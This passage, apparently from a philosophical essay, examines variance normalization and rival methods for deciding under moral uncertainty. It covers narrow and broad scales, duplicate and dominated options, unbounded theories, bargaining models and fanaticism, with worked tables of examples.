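The rest of the argument is the same as for Ann's vote. If T ranks A above a narrow leader B, the chance that the change puts A ahead is proportional to the gap T(A) − T(B). The improvement by T's standards is also equal to this gap, so the expected improvement is proportional to the square of the gap.

Summing over all pairs of options gives the theorem. For every theory to have the same chance of changing the decision per unit of added credence, the normalization must equalize the mean absolute difference. For every theory to have the same expected improvement, it must equalize the variance, because the squared differences within pairs add up to n times the sum of squared deviations from the mean.

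The proof needs several assumptions about what the decision-maker might believe and face:

- The probability distribution over normalized theories is smooth, so exact ties have no special probability.
- It treats all options symmetrically.
- It rules out almost no pattern of choice-worthiness.
- Whether one option turns up in a decision is independent of which others do.
- A technical bound keeps the averages over all decisions finite.

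Symmetry is the hardest of these conditions to accept. Moral theories agree on many questions. Almost all of them rank torturing someone for fun near the bottom, for example, so it will rarely be in close competition with another option. Yet the theorem gives a theory's evaluation of torture the same weight as its evaluation of a disputed option. A theory whose variance comes mostly from settled questions will therefore have less influence than its rivals on the disputed questions, where influence matters.

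Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalize the expected improvement because, by utilitarian standards, winning a decision about a pinprick matters far less than winning one about a million deaths. The choice makes little difference in the six-option example, where equalizing the mean absolute difference lets K's preference prevail above 24.3 percent credence and equalizing the variance lets it prevail above 25.4 percent.

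The unit used to measure improvement makes a larger difference. The theories have no common unit, so the paper requires the same normalization for making decisions and for measuring improvements. It says this does not sound like a strong constraint, but the result depends on it. If each improvement were instead measured as a share of the gap between the theory's best and worst options, and all theories still had to gain equally, K's preference in the example would prevail only above 36.6 percent. That threshold is higher than under any of the other rules. Using one scale for decisions and another for measuring influence is coherent, though perhaps inelegant.

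### Does support from two arguments settle the matter?

The paper introduces its conclusion as tentative but ends by calling variance normalization "the uniquely best statistical normalization method". The reason it gives is that this method follows from the most natural version of each argument, and no other rule has support from both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord base a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) on the paper but omit the other distances and the mean absolute difference, so a reader of the book would not learn that either argument has another version with a different result. They also keep the thesis's description of variance voting as "strongly supported" by equal say.

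Agreement between two arguments is good evidence when each has some force of its own. But the geometric argument yields the variance because Euclidean distance squares differences, and the paper admits that it has no decisive reason to use that distance. The voting argument does give a reason for squaring, since a larger gap increases both the chance of changing the decision and the benefit of doing so. The case for variance normalization therefore rests almost entirely on the voting argument. Anyone who rejects that argument's symmetry assumption, or its way of measuring improvements, will find little support for variance normalization in the geometry.

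The count also depends on which arguments one includes. Range normalization follows from the ℓ∞ distance and, for people's preferences, from the axioms of Dhillon and Mertens, which the paper does not compare with its own arguments. If both are counted, range normalization also has two arguments in its favor.

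## Which options count, and other objections, 2014 to 2026

A variance depends on which options are included and how much weight each one gets. The geometric argument starts from a finite list of equally weighted options. Many objections to variance normalization concern that list, because changing it can change the decision even when every theory's evaluation of the remaining options stays the same.

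### Narrow and broad normalization

Narrow normalization rescales the theories afresh in each decision, using only the options available there, as Lockhart's principle does. Broad normalization sets one scale for all the decisions a person might face. In an appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that any narrow rule can lead a decision-maker in a circle. Their example has three theories and three options:

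| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.9 | 1.0 | **1.1** |

Under a narrow rule, whichever of two options has more credence behind it wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

Normalizing over all three options at once removes the cycle. Each theory assigns the values 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the variances already match, and the last row of the table shows C ranked above B and B above A. A decision-maker who keeps this scale will also choose C when A is the only alternative.

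Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not think the circle is decisive. They give more weight to a different defect of narrow rules. Whether to tell a lie may matter little according to utilitarianism and a great deal according to a Kantian theory. A narrow rule cannot represent this difference, because it gives both theories the same variance in every decision.

Broad normalization needs a measure over options, meaning a weight for everything one might have to choose between. If the weights were the decision-maker's current credences about what she will face, the scale would shift whenever she learned something. She might then have to choose A while knowing that the new scale would later make her wish she had chosen B. The 2020 paper instead uses her fundamental prior, which is her credences before any evidence. It equalizes the average variance over all the sets of options she might face,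 weighted by their prior probability. In a group, people may have different priors, so somebody must pick one for everyone. The paper argues that combining preferences requires this anyway, since a group that disagrees about probabilities cannot have preferences that are both coherent and responsive to unanimity.

The choice of prior strongly affects how much influence a prohibition has. In Sophie's case, a lie was 2 standard deviations worse than a permitted option because half of all options were forbidden. If the prior gave forbidden options only 1 percent of the weight, a lie would be 10 standard deviations worse, and the same prohibition would have five times as much influence.

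Few people could say what share of all possible options are lies. The paper admits that a decision-maker will often have very little idea where an option falls in the whole distribution, and that narrow rules are easier to use. It replies that it offers a criterion of what is right under uncertainty, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question. This reply is standard in moral philosophy but less convincing here. If the rule is meant to supply a scale where no true one exists, it is of little use when nobody can work out that scale.

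In an early application, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built variance voting into software agents that learn by trial and error. They divided each theory's values by a standard deviation based on its average variance over the moments when the agent had to act. The agent's experience, rather than a prior, therefore determines which options count. But that experience depends on the agent's behavior, which depends on the scale, so their convergence result assumes that the variances also converge.

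### Duplicate and dominated options

Variance normalization violates Dhillon and Mertens's axiom about redundant options, and Armstrong presses a similar objection in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories, one that values only A and another that values only B, and that C is worthless on both. A and B tie. Now add A′, which both theories value exactly as they value A:

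| | A | B | C | A′ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Sum, variance normalization | 2 | **2.31** | 0 | 2 | |
| Sum, range normalization | **1** | **1** | 0 | **1** | |

Adding a copy of A raises the variance of Theory 1's values, so normalization shrinks them more, and B wins. Anyone who controls the list of options could therefore help B by entering A twice. Under range normalization, A and B stay tied.

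Weighting the options can fix this. If A and A′ get a sixth each, while B and C keep a third each, both theories have a variance of 2/9 and tie again. A prior would justify those weights when the copies are two ways of doing one thing, because it assigns them automatically. If "see the film" is split into "see it from the left" and "see it from the right", the two versions share the original probability.

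Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, accepts that this works for subdivisions but points out that it fails for additional options. If a second cinema starts showing the same film, the new option has its own probability, so the total weight on seeing the film increases. Gustafsson also endorses Pivato's complaint, in a 2022 review of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book, that the three give no independent reason for their measure. One could require exact duplicates to share a weight, but then a tiny difference in value between A and A′ would give each its own full weight again and change the scale abruptly.

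Armstrong's related worry is that irrelevant information can change the variance. He treats each option as a complete policy, with an instruction for every situation. Suppose a single yes-or-no choice is worth 1 or 0. There are two policies, and the variance is 1/4. If the decision-maker will first see a passing car, equally likely to be red or blue, there are four policies, because her answer can depend on the color. Their expected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the variance falls to 1/8, even though the car's color doesn't matter to anyone. This objection does not apply to the averaged variance favored in the 2020 paper, because splitting one decision into two identical decisions, each half as likely, leaves the average unchanged.

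Bad options cause trouble too, and here range normalization does no better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do. Three proposals are serious. The fourth, to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals, is worse than cash transfers on both theories. With equal credence in the two theories, variance normalization gives these totals:

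| | All species | Humans only | Total without rats | Total with rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 4.67 | **2.45** |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 4.90 | 0.71 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | **5.68** | 2.42 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | | −1.76 |

When the hopeless fourth application is added, the grant switches from disease eradication to cash transfers. The all-species theory assigns that application a value of −50, which makes the theory's standard deviation seven times as large and leaves its values for the serious proposals with little influence. The same switch happens under range normalization.

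Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest computing the variance only over the Pareto frontier, the options for which no alternative is better according to one theory without being worse according to another. This excludes the rats, but it also makes the scale for one theory depend on which other theories the decision-maker takes seriously, since these determine which options are on the frontier. Broad normalization makes a single application almost harmless, but the problem returns if the set of all possible options contains many bad ones.

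Two other proposals avoid counting options by using the outcome of a lottery. Armstrong's later post, *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, describes a lottery that picks a theory at random, in proportion to credence, and selects that theory's best option. The rule then equalizes the gap between the value each theory assigns to its best option and the expected value it assigns to the lottery. Adding copies of an option doesn't change the result, but more likely theories gain weight from the normalization as well as from their credence. If one theory has 90 percent credence and another has 10 percent, and each theory's best option is worthless under the other, the first gets 81 times the weight of the second instead of 9 times.

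*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) deals with two parties who face a random default if they cannot agree. It measures an option's value to each party by the probability that the default would leave that party worse off. This common scale also depends on a distribution over options. If the default really is what will happen when negotiations fail, the distribution has a justification that a prior lacks, but moral theories have no such default.

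### Theories without limits

Total utilitarianism has no best possible outcome, since one can always add another happy person. Gustafsson points out that its variance over all possible options is therefore undefined unless the options have weights. Even then, the variance is finite only if the weights shrink fast enough as the options' values grow.

Suppose a theory assigns option number n the value 2ⁿ, and that option has weight 3/4ⁿ. The weights add up to 1 and the mean is 3, but every option adds another 3 to the average squared value, so the variance is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the theory with no influence. Cutting off the list doesn't help much, because the standard deviation is about 17 over the first hundred options and about 173 over the first ten thousand. The added options have almost no chance of arising, yet they reduce the theory's influence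 tenfold.

The 2020 paper allows infinitely many options overall, provided that each decision contains finitely many. Its proof also assumes enough about the priors to keep the relevant averages finite. The theorem is correct under these assumptions, but variance normalization gives no answer for someone whose prior does not keep those averages finite.

### A worse result on every theory

Gustafsson argues that rules without real intertheoretic comparisons can lead, over a sequence of choices, to a result that is worse on every theory. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will favor one of them, raising her credence in it to 60 percent. Her options depend on which theory the argument favors:

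| Argument favors | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |

Narrow variance normalization again favors the more likely theory, so she goes up in either case. If Theory 1 is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of favoring it. Always going up then has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The same figures hold if Theory 2 is true. She can therefore know in advance, without comparing one theory's values with the other's, that her plan is worse whichever theory is correct.

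The stakes in this case depend on which argument she reads, which may seem contrived. In a longer case, Gustafsson has an independent chance event determine the stakes instead. With the same change in credence, narrow normalization again leads to a worse plan, worth 5.3 on both theories when one worth 6 is available.

The argument does not apply to broad normalization if its scale is well defined and stays fixed. Let one point on Theory 2 be worth k points on Theory 1. Going up in the first situation requires 0.6 × 1 to exceed 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. Going up in the second requires 0.6k to exceed 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. No fixed k satisfies both conditions. Gustafsson accepts that maximizing expected value with constant exchange rates never leads to such a plan, even if the rates are arbitrary. The argument therefore supports using a fixed scale, but not fixing it by the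 variance in particular.

Gustafsson's remaining objection to the broad version is that it makes what a person ought to do now depend on her past credences. A Bayesian might reply that present credences already come from earlier ones, but ordinary decisions require only the present ones. Under the broad version, two people who agree about every theory and every fact could have to act differently because they started with different priors.

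A fixed scale also doesn't prevent violations of unanimity if context can alter the credences too freely. *Accounting for Context* (2026) identifies a class of rules for moral uncertainty that have this problem when a change of context can produce any pattern of credences. These rules sometimes fail to prefer one option to another even though every theory ranks it higher.

### Bargaining instead of a common scale

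Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009 that a person should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain with one another and then vote. In the online discussion of *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt tested whether such bargaining amounts to a normalization. In his example, the decision-maker will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability:

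| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory I | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories are mirror images, so any normalization that doesn't depend on the names of theories and options must leave them on this scale. At a credence of 2/3 in Theory I, C and D both score 2/3, and above that credence C scores highest.

Cotton-Barratt modeled the bargaining with the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He assumed that without one, the decision would go to a theory picked at random, with probability equal to its credence. This gives Theory I an expected value of 1 and Theory II an expected value of 1/2. If they agree on A for certain and on C with probability y, their gains are y/2 and 1/2 − y, and the product is largest when y is 1/4. Cotton-Barratt called the approach ad hoc and assumed, correctly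 but without proof, that A would be certain. Theory II gives up the choice between A and B, where it has less at stake, in return for a three-quarters chance of D. At a credence slightly above 2/3, every symmetric normalization requires C, while the bargain still favors D.

The figure of 1/4 depends on the version of the Nash solution and the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt later used a version that raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. With the same fallback, it gives C a probability of 1/3 here. If the fallback is the worst available result for each theory, C gets a probability of 0. Bargaining avoids choosing a common scale but still requires choosing a fallback, and theories that exist only in one person's head have no natural one. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) instead gives the parliament a voting rule under which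 each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the Nash approach mainly with maximizing expected choice-worthiness, where each theory's choice-worthiness is scaled by its range or variance. They find that the two approaches handle dominated options about equally well, and tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing expected choice-worthiness is better overall. One reason is that the Nash approach favors compromise in an odd way. It may recommend splitting a donation between poverty and animal welfare, but it rates giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, as equally good.

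Their other reason is that the result can depend on whether one considers decisions separately or together. For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to prevent human extinction or to help homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and in common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. Under the Nash approach, she should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, the approach can instead require her to let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which is nearly the best combination on both theories.

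Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximizing expected choice-worthiness has no direct counterpart to this problem, which is true on a fixed scale. But narrow variance normalization has much the same problem, since it produces two ties when Jenny decides separately and the compromise when she decides jointly.

The best argument for bargaining concerns fanaticism, in which theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes dominate decisions. In both the 2019 draft and the published version (2023), Cotton-Barratt and Greaves find the Nash approach somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but not immune. Suppose a theory with 99 percent credence favors one option by 1 point, and a theory with 1 percent credence favors another by 1 point. If failing to agree would leave the first theory 1,000 points worse off than giving way, and the second only 1 point worse off, the Nash approach selects the second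 theory's option. In the draft, they also leave open whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

Variance normalization prevents a theory from dominating merely because its values are large everywhere, but it offers less protection when a theory's stakes are concentrated in rare cases. If a theory forbids one option in a million and is otherwise indifferent, a forbidden option is 1,000 standard deviations worse than the rest under broad normalization. A credence of 0.1 percent in that theory then outweighs a difference of almost one standard deviation on a theory that is nearly certain. Narrow normalization limits the gap to 2 standard deviations when there are two options, but it allows circular choices.

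Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, formally define fanaticism and propose replacing the average over theories with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. These rules reduce the influence of outlying theories, but they still need a common scale. Unlike an average, they also need a common zero, because adding 100 to all of one theory's values can change which option has the highest median.
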